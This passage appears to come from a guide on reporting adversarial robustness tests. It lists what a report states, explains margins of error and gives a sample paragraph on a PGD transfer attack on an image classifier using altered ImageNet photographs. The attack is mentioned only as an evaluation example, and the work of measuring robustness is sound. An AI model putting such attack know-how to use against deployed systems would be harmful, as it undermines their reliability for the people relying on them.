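- the target model's exact version and provider, the version of the test code, and how the code prepared each input, including any system prompt or filters
- the number of tries per item, the judge and its measured error rate
- the score with its margin of error, the score on clean counterparts, and whether anyone also attacked the target directly.

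The margin of error depends on what the score is used to measure. In AI 800-3, a report from February 2026, NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of items from its expected accuracy on similar items. If the target's replies don't vary, 78% is exact for the 1,850 photographs. As an estimate for other photographs that the maker might have altered and kept in the same way, it has a margin of about 1.9 percentage points. Neither the score nor the margin applies to a different attack.

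Space is not a good reason to leave this information out, since the item list, hashes and logs can go in an appendix. For the example, the main text would need only a paragraph like this:

> The test used 1,850 altered ImageNet photographs from a file of 2,000 with no named author. The measured changes suggest that the photographs were altered using PGD with a budget of 8/255, and control runs suggest that ResNet-50 was the source model. The number of steps and the number of discarded images are unknown. Six of 300 inspected labels were wrong, which puts the 95% upper limit on the label error rate at 4%. The target's accuracy fell from 90% on the originals to 78% on the altered photographs, but the 78% is not an estimate of robust accuracy. Accuracy fell to 6% on 100 photographs when the attack was aimed at the target itself. Hand checks confirmed 235 failures.
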